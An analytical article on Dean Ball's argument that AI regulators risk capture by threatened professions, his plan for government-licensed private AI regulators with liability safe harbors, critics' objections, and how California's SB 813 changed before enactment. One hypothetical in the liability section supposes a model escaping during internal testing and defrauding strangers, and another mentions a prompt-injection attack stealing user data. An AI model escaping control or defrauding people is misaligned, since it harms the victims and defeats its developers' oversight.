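# Dean Ball on the capture of AI regulators and his plan for licensed private regulators

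## 2024 to early 2025: why Ball expected an AI regulator to be captured

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on AI policy who has argued since 2024 that a government agency with power over AI models would end up serving organised interests instead of the public. In 2025 he proposed that government instead license competing private bodies to certify AI developers. SB 813, a California bill that began as a version of his idea, became law in September 2026.

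When he first made the argument, Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and wrote a newsletter called Hyperdimensional. He had earlier worked on state and local government at the Hoover Institution, according to podcast notes from CSIS, a Washington think tank, titled *The State and Local AI Regulation Landscape with Dean Ball*. By spring 2025 he had added fellowships at Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, and at the Foundation for American Innovation. He then joined the White House science office, and in 2026 he moved to OpenAI, as Axios reported in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

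Ball drew on an old idea in economics, regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve an organised interest instead of the public. George Stigler, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, gave the theory its classic form in 1971. He held that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Capture is a central topic of public choice, the branch of economics that explains what governments do by the incentives of officials, politicians and lobbyists. To predict what an agency will do, a public choice economist looks beyond its statute to what its staff stand to gain or lose.

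In Stigler's version, the captor is the industry the agency regulates. Ball mostly has other captors in mind, and much of the dispute over his argument is about that difference.

### SB 1047 and its Frontier Model Division

In 2024, Ball criticized model-based regulation, which sets rules for AI models and their development rather than for what people do with them. The closest thing to it in the United States was SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, describes the version Ball was writing about.

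The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would pose no unreasonable risk of a "critical harm". That term included mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. "Other grave harms" of comparable severity counted too.

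Each developer would certify its compliance every year to a new Frontier Model Division in the state government. The division would also advise the Attorney General on violations, accredit outside auditors and charge developers fees to cover its costs. A five-member board would supervise the division, and only the Attorney General could sue.

Wiener removed the Division from the bill in August 2024, and on 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill while endorsing its safety aims (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The Division was never created, so Ball's predictions about how it would behave cannot be tested.

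### The school example

Ball made the forecast in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which appeared in the same week as another piece of his that Lawfare dated 17 June 2024. He assumes that over ten to twenty years, perhaps sooner, AI will clash with the economic interests of entrenched, politically influential groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. He also assumes that these groups put pressure on regulators, either directly or through politicians they also pressure. He then asks the reader to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division.

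If criminals used AI to build bioweapons or launch $500 million cyberattacks, Ball expects that the FBI and other agencies would step in. Without such crimes, the Division's staff would have little to do besides file certifications. Ball doubts that they would stay idle for long. People at a new agency want to prove its worth and their own, so they look for something to police.

Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, or move them to private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and start to lay off staff. California's teachers' unions are among the most powerful political groups in the state, and politicians treat even the threat of layoffs as an emergency. The Division isn't responsible for schools, but it regulates the models used for teaching, since Ball expects large general models to beat ones built for a single task. Legislators and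 unions therefore ask it whether the AI tutors are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens when a child asks one how to make a bomb.

The Division has no authority over any of that, but it has many promises about "reasonable assurance" on file. Experts in the field disagree about best practice, so an official under pressure can always judge such a promise inadequate. That leads to a stern letter, a subpoena, or a lawsuit that is nominally about catastrophic risk. Whatever the judge decides, grateful legislators may give the Division more staff and wider authority in the next session.

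Ball adds that many education products would be fine-tunes, which are existing models that a company has adapted with extra training. SB 1047 set no minimum cost for these, only a threshold of computing power that the Division could change. Ball saw no reason why the Division could not lower the threshold until it controlled nearly every model relevant to education or legal services. He summarizes his argument by saying that regulation "does not spin out of control on day one".

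He meant the story to cover model-based regulators in general, and invited readers to substitute any entrenched group they liked. Some of its steps apply more widely than others.

The threshold step in Ball's argument depends almost entirely on how SB 1047 was drafted, and he overstated it. He wrote that the Division could change the threshold for fine-tunes at will, but the text analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection fixed it at 3 × 10^25 operations until 2027. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, that is something like $30 million of computing, surely far more than a maker of school software would spend on adapting a model. From 2027 the Division would reset the threshold every year by regulation, but it had to target the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harms, so a threshold low enough to catch maths tutors would have been hard to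 defend. Ball was right, however, that fine-tunes had no price floor. The committee said that only the legislature could alter the $100 million minimum, but this was true only of newly trained models.

The use of certifications as leverage also depends on how the law is drafted, though less. "Reasonable assurance" is a loose standard, and a law with measurable requirements would leave an official less room. Ball also leaves out that the bill let the Attorney General seek an injunction or a shutdown only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a suit prompted by teachers' unions would probably have failed. But the pressure Ball describes could work even if the state lost, because a subpoena is already a burden and the official would get the political reward regardless of the outcome.

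The idle agency Ball describes is a product of SB 1047's narrow remit, and the committee's version would have kept the staff busier than he suggests. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before releasing a covered model. This would have given officials real work and much more leverage over developers than storing their documents would. Fees from developers would also have made the Division's budget harder for legislators to threaten, as Ball imagines them doing, but the governor and legislative leaders would have chosen its entire board, leaving it open to political pressure in another way.

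Threatened groups will lobby any regulator of AI models, and any regulator of a general-purpose model has some power over everything people do with it. Both points still applied after the Division was removed from the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill's supporters attributed the change to worries about "excessive institutional overhead", which is a different complaint from Ball's. The final bill kept a nine-member board that could still adjust the computing thresholds, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047*, and developers were to send statements of compliance to the Attorney General, according to the Carnegie Endowment. California's attorney general is an elected politician, and hardly less exposed to pressure from a teachers' union than a civil servant would be.

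Ball's argument also applies to federal regulators. Doctors, lawyers and teachers have national lobbies, so his two assumptions hold in Washington too. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), the Lawfare piece from that same week, Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wanted any regulation of AI models to be federal. A federal rule might still be better than fifty state ones, but Ball's argument gives no reason to expect a federal model regulator to avoid capture.

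One reader who commented on the essay accepted all of Ball's concerns but drew the opposite conclusion, that minimal regulation now might prevent worse regulation later. The reader argued that if a scandal broke, such as a teacher using AI to cover up the abuse of pupils, an existing agency would yield a little to pressure in order to be seen to act. Without an agency, politicians would write a new law in a panic, and the reader feared that it would be broader and worse while suffering from all the same incentives.

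This is a good reply, because Ball doesn't compare the Division with any alternative. He shows an agency under pressure and leaves the reader to assume that the pressure would have no effect if the agency didn't exist. He came closer to an answer the following year, when he wrote that fights between consumers and threatened professions belong in legislatures, where politicians have to face them openly. That is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't show that a legislature reacting to a scandal would do less damage than an agency.

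### The 2025 version, and whom Ball feared

Ball made the argument more fully in section 2.1 of *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. By then he had come to believe that rules on the uses of AI were not enough and that frontier AI companies needed governing. In July, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball still opposed a single government regulator.

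This time Ball says he is using public choice theory, and he begins with the textbook case, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit their business, often without any corruption. In a complex technical field, the firms know far more than the officials about how to measure and reduce risks, so officials find it hard not to defer to them.

Ball accepts this but moves on quickly, for two reasons. He says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for regulatory moats, meaning rules that keep competitors out. And far more other interests could try to sway the regulator. He lists schools and universities, healthcare, financial services, lawyers, media companies and various other white-collar professions, which include some of the most powerful lobbies in American politics. He grants that they have every right to defend their interests, but a central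 regulator of frontier AI would give them all one place to do it, which he calls a "chokepoint". Any of them could press the regulator for rules that slow AI development or make the products less useful.

Ball's example is a rule that a licensed human must review AI output that competes with the work of a licensed profession. His source is a bill in the Nevada Senate, so it did not take an AI regulator to propose such a rule. His footnotes cite similar precedents, in which bar regulators faced new legal technology and local governments faced the sharing economy. These are decent evidence that threatened groups fight new technology through whatever rule-makers they can reach, but weaker evidence that a central AI agency would add much to what those groups can already do, which the chokepoint argument depends on. Ball partly concedes this when he writes that such risks attend almost any regulation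 of any technology, and will probably arise with AI whatever approach governments take. He claims they are especially acute when one body regulates a general-purpose technology, which seems right, since a bar regulator can obstruct AI only in law.

So Ball feared the professions and institutions that AI threatens, and the politicians who depend on them, more than he feared the AI companies.

Ball does not list AI safety advocates among the groups he expected to capture a regulator. In the 2024 essay, he takes the stated intentions behind SB 1047 at face value and expects the trouble to come later, from outside. Section 2.1 of the 2025 paper does not name safety groups among the special interests. Ball comes nearest to the subject in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, which he wrote after the veto. One of the bill's sponsors, he notes, had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union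 SAG-AFTRA, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He worried that the safety movement could turn into "just another generic left-wing cause", and hoped it would not. This worry about the movement's potential allies fits his larger theory, because it involves a threatened profession using a safety bill for its own ends, but he does not claim that safety advocates would capture an agency.

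The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and applies the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory to AI. The name comes from the idea that Baptists and bootleggers both support a ban on alcohol sales, Baptists on principle and bootleggers for profit. In R Street's account, sincere safety advocates supply the moral case for strict rules, and large AI companies use those rules to burden smaller rivals. The argument depends on companies using rules this way, which Ball says technology companies seldom do.

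### What research on industry influence adds

Ball's only citation for that claim is a law article by Lina Khan on how Amazon grew by working around antitrust law. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of them the expert doubted that it was happening or would work. One said that regulatory barriers mean little when a training run already costs a billion dollars.

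Ball therefore has support on moats, but most of the experts feared industry influence for a different reason, which was that it would produce weak rules or none. They described companies steering which problems policymakers discuss (15 of 17 interviews), lobbying and doing other direct advocacy (13), shaping academic research (10) and controlling what information the government sees (9). Deliberate delay came up only once, in connection with the bodies that write technical standards. Most of the experts did not think US AI policy was already captured.

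Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research and media reports, then marked 249 instances by hand in 100 news articles. The articles dated from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and evasion or contentious readings of existing law, such as copyright and privacy law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Because they counted what journalists chose to report at moments of heavy lobbying, their figures show which tactics attract notice but not how often those tactics succeed.

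Neither team looked for capture by teachers or doctors, so their findings don't show whether Ball was right to consider the professions the greater danger. The findings do weaken his reason for considering the industry the smaller one, which is that companies rarely lobby for moats. A company that wants lenient rules doesn't need a moat, and can get those rules through the deference to expertise that Ball describes. The professions would also press a regulator for more obstruction and the developers for less, and Ball does not say which he would expect to win.

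The Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, thinks the developers are the likeliest to capture regulators. His premises are close to Ball's: interest groups decide political outcomes, and the public interest plays at best an incidental part. But he expects the AI industry to gain political strength as it grows, so that by the time policymakers understand the technology, they can no longer control it. He also expects the first companies in the market to lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach, a kind of moat-building that Ball discounts. His remedies include a new agency dedicated to AI, which is what Ball most wanted to avoid. Callander admits that the industry might capture an agency, but thinks a dedicated one, set up before the industry is too strong, would be harder to capture. He offers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which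 Congress created only after the abuses of the 2000s, as an example of acting too late.

Ball's last argument in section 2.1 would apply whichever group turned out to be stronger. He points out that traditional regulation gives government a monopoly on regulating. Americans distrust monopolies nearly everywhere else, yet almost everyone takes this one for granted. Ball suggests that the monopoly causes or worsens many of the problems of capture. His main influence here, he says, is Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. If several bodies did the regulating, no single one would be the chokepoint. Ball claims only that competition would ease these problems "imperfectly", and his caution is warranted, because the same lobbies could still influence the single legislature that licenses the competitors.

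## Early 2025: how licensed private regulators would work

Ball's design starts from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Hadfield worked at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a frontier developer that Ball's plan would cover. They thought governments knew too little about AI to write good rules for it, and that industry bodies with enough knowledge weren't accountable to voters.

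The proposed remedy divides the work between government and private regulators. The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every car company must hire one of them. One regulator might require written procedures, while another might run its own software over the cars' driving data to find dangerous behaviour. Companies can switch regulators to save money or trouble. In theory they can't switch to a lenient one, because a regulator that misses the government's target loses its license.

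Ball kept the licenses and the competition, but he made participation voluntary for developers and would not have government set target results in advance. Private regulators would write the safety standards, and government would mainly check that they were competent to certify developers against those standards. Ball suggests that lawmakers could add targets later, such as a number of incidents causing injury or damage, once there is enough data on real harms.

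The missing targets are understandable, since frontier AI has no measure comparable to an accident rate. When Hadfield and Clark applied their scheme to frontier models in a later version of the paper, they had to rely on a panel of experts to judge whether a private regulator's tests gave "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. But without even a loose target like that, private regulators can compete by being more lenient, so Ball needs another way to stop them.

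### Why private bodies

Early in 2025 Ball argued in his newsletter that nobody yet knew how to govern AI, and that government was poorly suited to finding out by experiment. Government can imprison people and seize their property, so there is good reason to make its rules slow to change. A private body has no such powers, so it can revise its methods often.

In the April paper, Ball adds that whoever governs AI will need to use AI. He imagines regulators that generate tests for new models automatically, or monitor developers with tightly restricted AI agents. Government agencies are usually late to adopt new technology, and he thinks it's risky to bet that they will change in time.

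He also doubts that legislators would pay for a good agency. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the federal agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties support its work, yet it runs on outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut. Philanthropists already want to fund AI governance. Developers also need an intermediary they trust in order to share safety information. Sharing it directly risks an antitrust investigation, and they may fear that a government intermediary would use the information against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed body, had already begun to act as an intermediary. Ball acknowledges that government can hire experts, as the British and American AI safety institutes had done.

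The argument about money also counts against Ball's plan, which needs a public body to oversee the private regulators. A legislature that underfunds export controls could underfund that body too. Hadfield and Clark treat this as a core risk of private regulation and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They describe the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight before the crashes as "grossly underfunded and inadequate".

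### The seven elements

Ball sets out the plan in seven parts:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private regulators, which must have technical and legal credibility and show that they are independent of the industry.
2. AI developers can choose to seek certification from one of these regulators, which publishes safety and security standards and audits each developer once a year.
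3. A certified developer gets a safe harbor, meaning that people harmed when someone else misuses its models cannot sue it for damages.
4. The commission periodically audits each private regulator and decides whether to renew its license.
5. The safe harbor does not cover a developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private regulator can withdraw a developer's protection for breaking the standards.
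7. The commission can revoke a regulator's license for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

A federal commission would include officials such as the director of the White House science office, along with members whom Congress and the President appoint from outside government. A state commission might include the state's attorney general, the heads of its public research universities, and appointees of the governor and legislature. Either commission could approve applicants, investigate regulators and the developers they certify, and revoke licenses. It would have no broad power to make rules, and would ideally judge applicants only on whether they could do the technical work.

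These limits address much of the capture problem Ball had described earlier. A teachers' union could not get a rule on AI tutors from the commission, because the commission could not write one. The union could still press politicians to appoint sympathetic commissioners, who would decide which private regulators keep their licenses. One newsletter reader worried that private regulators would be open to government interference, as the reader believed American university accreditors are. Ball replied that people will always have concerns about whoever sets standards, and again offered competition as a partial remedy.

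Private regulators could work in many states at once, so a developer might need only one certificate even if several states passed the law. Ball still preferred a federal version, partly because he thought federal agencies had the expertise to choose regulators well.

A developer could give up its protection and leave at any time. Ball told his newsletter readers that the plan was therefore "all upside" for developers. He also saw the freedom to leave as a second kind of competition, between private regulation as a whole and the existing law.

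The policy researcher Anton Leicht worries about developers' right to leave the scheme. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, he calls the proposal strong overall, but asks what would keep a developer in the scheme if it believed its next model would transform the world. Such a company might expect existing courts and lawsuits to matter very little afterwards. Leicht grants that this case is unusual, but thinks many of the worst outcomes lie in cases like it. Government would have to keep its own ability to inspect models and intervene before release, but might let that ability wither if private regulators did the everyday work.

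This objection is hard to answer within the plan, because a private regulator's strongest sanction is to withdraw a certificate, and that can't stop a company that no longer wants one. *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, a second piece by Leicht, published in The Dispatch in July 2025, goes a little far in saying that private governance acts mostly after the fact, since the annual audits come before any harm.

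### The case against lawsuits over misuse

The plan depends on developers wanting protection from tort liability, the duty to pay damages for wrongfully injuring someone or their property. Most proposals for AI liability rely on negligence, under which a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Software companies had long escaped most such suits, but Ball warned in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay from early 2025, that this was ending. He pointed to a federal appeal court that had let a case proceed against Snap over a feature that showed users their speed and had led to car crashes. Judges could extend such reasoning to AI without a new statute.

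Ball accepts that tort law should govern much of what people do with AI, but he objects to making the developer pay when a customer misuses a model. If someone defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims can't sue the telephone company. An electricity company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a criminal uses its electricity to run a computer. Ball argues that AI will similarly be a foundation for other activity. Negligence also depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and it is hard to name a misuse of general intelligence that a developer could not have foreseen.

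Judges and juries with no particular expertise would decide these cases, and a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Plaintiffs would also have reason to sue whoever had the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on a model from Anthropic. If a business used Manus and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if it had little to do with the harm. Only about half the money defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines.

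In the newsletter version of the plan, Ball also argued that certification would remove a reason for developers to keep flaws secret. Without it, a developer that discovers a rare but disastrous flaw that is expensive to fix may do better in court if it says nothing, because it can later claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

The telephone comparison is weaker than the rest because a telephone company can do little about what callers say, while an AI developer trains its model to refuse some requests and can often watch for illicit use. Ball lists such safeguards among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. He also notes that telephone and electricity companies face heavy regulation in return for their protection, so the comparison supports his shield only if the private regulators are demanding.

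A reader of the liability essay raised the problem of bystanders. Ball had been exploring contracts between AI companies and their customers as a way to divide risk, but a bystander hasn't signed a contract. The reader wrote that if a careless developer doesn't pay, the loss stays with someone who is less to blame and could have done less to prevent it.

The objection applies equally to the April plan. A victim could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be penniless or impossible to find. Ball praises the vaccine scheme for getting money to victims but proposes no similar fund for AI.

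Leicht criticizes the use of liability as an incentive. If developers join only because they fear lawsuits, the plan works only while that fear lasts, and legislators who support it have a reason not to fix tort law. Ball had said that he rejected the "casino" of unpredictable verdicts. Leicht replies that the plan preserves this unpredictability and uses it to push companies into the scheme. Every company outside the scheme, including makers of quite different technologies, would still face unpredictable verdicts.

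### How far the shield would reach

Ball's newsletter proposed protecting certified developers from all tort liability in the state. The April paper narrowed this protection to liability for misuse by users. Under that version, a certified developer could be sued if its model escaped during internal testing and began defrauding strangers. Certified developers could also still be sued under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws.

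Several newsletter readers thought the original shield went too far. One wanted good audit scores to reduce developers' liability but not eliminate it, because rules can't cover every risk and companies that may have to pay for a bad outcome will look for dangers the standards don't cover. Another asked what would happen if a certified startup's financial agent cheated elderly customers out of millions. Letting the startup keep its protection would be unjust, the reader argued, but protection that it lost automatically in such a case would not be worth much. Ball answered that the outcome would depend on whether the developer had deployed the agent itself or sold it to other firms, and that such a blatant failure would probably point to some malfeasance.

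Ball was willing to weaken the safe harbor from liability. One option was to hold a developer liable for any harm serious enough that it lost its certificate. Another, which he kept in the April paper, was to limit the safe harbor to harms below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers and does $40 million of damage. The hospital could recover money from the developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the criminal instead shut down a power grid and did $2 billion of damage, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, and the victims could win by proving that it had not. Legislators could instead remove all protection above the cap. Someone would have to estimate the damage before the case began,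 and Ball says the law should name a neutral party to do so.

He also considered using the weaker presumption for every claim, which he expected would lead some developers to stay out.

The cap is hard to reconcile with another of Ball's arguments. He doubted that the threat of lawsuits would make companies guard against catastrophes, because damages on that scale would bankrupt nearly all of them, and companies tend to ignore risks they could not survive. If so, the cap would allow lawsuits over the largest harms, where they deter least, while blocking them over smaller harms that a company could afford to pay for and would take more care to avoid. An analyst who put questions to Ball about the April paper wanted a much lower cap, two or three times the median of the largest American tort verdicts, or roughly $50 million to $70 million. Developers would also have to carry insurance, so that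 insurers would examine their testing. Ball had already said that insurers wouldn't cover the risk until they had far more data from real use.

Some readers doubted that certificates would mean anything, since nobody yet had tests good enough to show that an advanced model was safe. Ball largely agreed, but he thought the science was improving quickly and would be better by the time a law could take effect, at least a year later. The policy researcher Miles Brundage also exchanged comments with him in a public document, but Brundage stresses in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal* that they reached no conclusion.

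### Two developers and one lax regulator

Ball expected the objection that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. He answered that when a regulator loses its license, all the developers it has certified lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

In his example, Company A and Company B both choose Regulator C, which everyone knows is lax. In the newsletter version, C has privately agreed to overlook some failings at B, which is short of computing power. B then releases a model without an expensive defence against a well-known prompt injection (a trick that hijacks a model through the text it reads), and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. State attorneys general investigate and discover the deal, and C loses its license. A has a clean record and can find another regulator, though it would have done better to avoid C. B may struggle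 to find a regulator that will take the risk.

The threat does give A a reason to care how its regulator treats other clients, but it becomes less believable as more developers sign up with C. If most of the industry were C's clients, revoking C's license would expose them all to lawsuits at once, the disruption Ball designed the shield to prevent. All of them would lobby against revocation, and the appointed commissioners would have little to gain by resisting. Public choice economists look for this kind of incentive, but Ball does not look for it in his own commission.

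Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument, and says he made it blunt so that the commission would use it only for serious misconduct. When a reader asked what would stop a "cavalier" regulator, he answered that revocation would have serious drawbacks for a state, so the harm would have to be quite bad, and that this would make regulators especially careful about major harms. A government probably would act after a data theft on that scale, when doing nothing would be politically worse, but it is much less likely to act over careless audits that have not yet hurt anyone. Hadfield and Clark would also let government suspend a license or attach conditions to it, and Ball's plan would be stronger with those milder penalties.

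The Dispatch piece compares private AI regulators to the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to risky loans before 2008, and points out that serious scrutiny came only after the crash. A newsletter reader who worked in mortgage finance added that bad loans can look healthy for years, until a recession. A lax AI regulator might similarly go years without a visible failure. The analyst who wanted a lower cap suggested making private regulators deposit money that they would forfeit for failures, since losing money already paid in is a stronger deterrent than losing future fees. The deposits could also compensate victims, filling one of the gaps in Ball's plan.

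Company A also needs another regulator to move to. Hadfield and Clark warn that where only two or three companies develop a type of AI, there may not be enough business to support competing regulators. Ball counts the small number of frontier developers as an advantage because government can keep track of them, but having so few also makes his market harder to sustain. He hoped that specialised regulators would appear for open models, startups or robotics, though these would be of little use to a frontier developer that had just lost its regulator. Asked for a working example, he named the junior market of the London Stock Exchange, where each listed company must hire one of several competing advisers to vet it and report breaches.

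National security concerns could shrink the market further. Leicht expects governments to treat the most advanced models as strategic assets, and perhaps to exempt their developers from private regulation, arguing that private regulators can't protect their secrets. If governments instead made the regulators meet costly security standards, few new ones could afford to enter, and officials would in effect choose which survived.

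Ball also worried about who would staff these bodies. Many of the experts they needed would come from frontier developers, and some would own shares in them. He suggested requiring staff to sell those shares, keeping people with recent industry jobs off the boards, and capping the proportion of employees with industry experience. The commission could check compliance in its audits. These rules would limit personal ties, but even a regulator with no such ties would depend on developers choosing it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* later raised this problem.

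## 2025 to September 2026: how California's SB 813 changed before it became law

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. On 26 March Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a plan to let private bodies certify AI, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Ball published his framework paper the following month.

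Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball was a fellow by that spring, sponsored the bill, which in California means promoting the idea to legislators. Ball praised the bill in a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. He said that agencies as they now operate would find it very hard to keep up with AI, and that SB 813 could help. Gillian Hadfield, whose work with Clark had influenced his plan, also praised the bill. The release described Ball only as a research fellow at George Mason University and did not mention his tie to the sponsor. Ball says he neither drafted nor reviewed any of the bill's text.

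### March 2025: immunity for certified AI

The first version called private regulators multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. The Attorney General would designate at least one, for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing AI models and for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting on their own. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not change it, so the private regulators would set the standards, as Ball wanted.

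In return, the bill would have shielded anyone sued for personal injury or property damage over certified AI, including a business that had bought it, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. Ball's April plan protected only developers, and only when someone else misused their models. It did not protect a developer who had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 29 April, called this "near total immunity". It described a hypothetical company that puts certified self-driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the bill would prevent the family from suing either the company or the developer. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to Ball's April plan, under which the family could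 still have sued the fleet company.

Other objections from the committee's staff apply to both the bill and Ball's plan. The staff argued that immunity gives a company a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about a danger could later make a harm look intentional. Ball had argued nearly the reverse, that certification would stop developers from hiding flaws. But his exception for recklessness would give companies some of the same reason not to look, since recklessness is easier to prove against a company that knew of the danger. The annual audits in his plan might still find dangers that a company had avoided looking for.

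The staff also expected MROs to lower their standards to win clients, and doubted that the Attorney General could oversee them. Each MRO would audit its own independence and report the result. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become an MRO itself, and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify. A public choice economist would want to examine such an interest, even if the sponsor's motives are good.

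A group of academics and civil society experts in AI wrote in support of the bill. They argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could write strong standards while still answering to government. They made a good case for letting experts write the standards, but said little about why certified companies need immunity.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, made the best argument against the shield. They said that a company could already tell a court it had followed an MRO's standards if those standards were good, and that injured people should not lose their rights because of poor ones. A coalition of consumer and children's groups added that the Attorney General would have to designate an MRO even if no applicant was good enough.

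The technology industry opposed this version too. TechNet, a trade association, wanted California to use established international standards bodies and complained that the MROs would leave out industry's views. The California Chamber of Commerce said the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise and that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. Ball had told his readers that private governance was "all upside" for developers, but two of the main business lobbies opposed it when it offered developers more protection than he was asking for. Trade associations represent many companies that would never seek certification, so frontier developers may have felt differently.

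### How the liability protection disappeared

The bill lost this protection in two steps. McNerney agreed to the first in response to the Judiciary Committee's concerns, and the committee then passed the bill 10–0. From 1 May, the text gave developers of certified AI only a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care, and gave other companies no protection. MROs would certify particular models and applications instead of certifying developers, and the Attorney General would write conflict-of-interest rules for MROs.

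The presumption offered developers much less protection than immunity. Someone who sues for negligence already has to prove a lack of reasonable care, so a developer would have gained little beyond a helpful argument in court. Ball had expected protection this weak to discourage some developers from taking part.

The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews costs. Its staff warned that the presumption might encourage lawsuits and complicate trials, which cost about $10,500 per day in court. They also expected the Attorney General's new duties to be expensive. On 23 May the committee held the bill, which stopped it for the rest of the year.

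McNerney took the second step on 5 January 2026, when he deleted the presumption altogether. The Senate's floor analysis of that version, which CalMatters reproduces, gives no reason for the deletion, and its section on costs still describes the presumption as part of the bill. Judging by the earlier objections, he probably wanted to remove the feature that the trial lawyers and consumer groups most disliked and to avoid the possible court costs. Both groups were still listed as opponents later that month, but they were no longer listed by July.

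If the lawyers' opposition helped remove the protection, an organised profession influenced AI policy through the legislature, with no AI agency involved. Ball had included lawyers among the interests he feared. But the committee's staff and the consumer groups had their own good reasons for opposing immunity, so it would be wrong to attribute the change to lobbying alone.

### From a commission to an existing agency

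The January version replaced the Attorney General with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission and renamed the private regulators independent verification organizations, or IVOs. This brought the bill closer to Ball's plan in some respects. Members of the commission could not work for an AI developer or own shares in one, and had to wait a year after leaving before working for an IVO. Each IVO would propose a definition of acceptable risk and measurable targets for meeting it. Hadfield and Clark had also wanted targets, but set by government.

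Without any legal protection, however, developers had less reason to take part. TechNet correctly complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", but it had also opposed the earlier version, which offered a very large incentive. Fathom compared IVOs to the organisations behind financial accounting standards and LEED certificates for green buildings. Builders seek green certificates, which give them no immunity from lawsuits, because some tenants and buyers value them. AI customers might value a safety certificate too, but Fathom had no evidence yet that they would. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 on 27 January.

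In June McNerney rewrote the bill again, and this version departed furthest from Ball's ideas. A seven-member commission would now write the standards, a power Ball's commission would not have had. The standards would have two tiers, the lower testing whether an AI system met the requirements of state law and the upper whether it went well beyond them. IVOs would be auditors qualified to apply the upper tier.

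The new commission would also have given organised interests a direct role. Two seats were for people from businesses that develop or use AI, although the January version had barred anyone employed by such a company. Another seat was for a representative of workers' interests, and one was for the head of the state accountancy board. To someone who accepts Ball's theory of capture, this looks like the chokepoint he warned about, with interest groups already holding seats. The standards were voluntary, so the commission could not have forced a rule on a developer, but the Chamber of Commerce worried that companies might have to meet them in practice.

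The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, sets out the arguments over this version. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked having a permanent body that could update the standards, since technical rules in a statute might be outdated before they took effect. The Omidyar Network and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, also supported the bill. Encode, an AI safety group, wanted the legislature to make some of the appointments, and McNerney agreed to let each house's leadership choose one member. The committee's amendments also gave the accountancy board's seat to an accountant with AI auditing experience, whom the governor would appoint.

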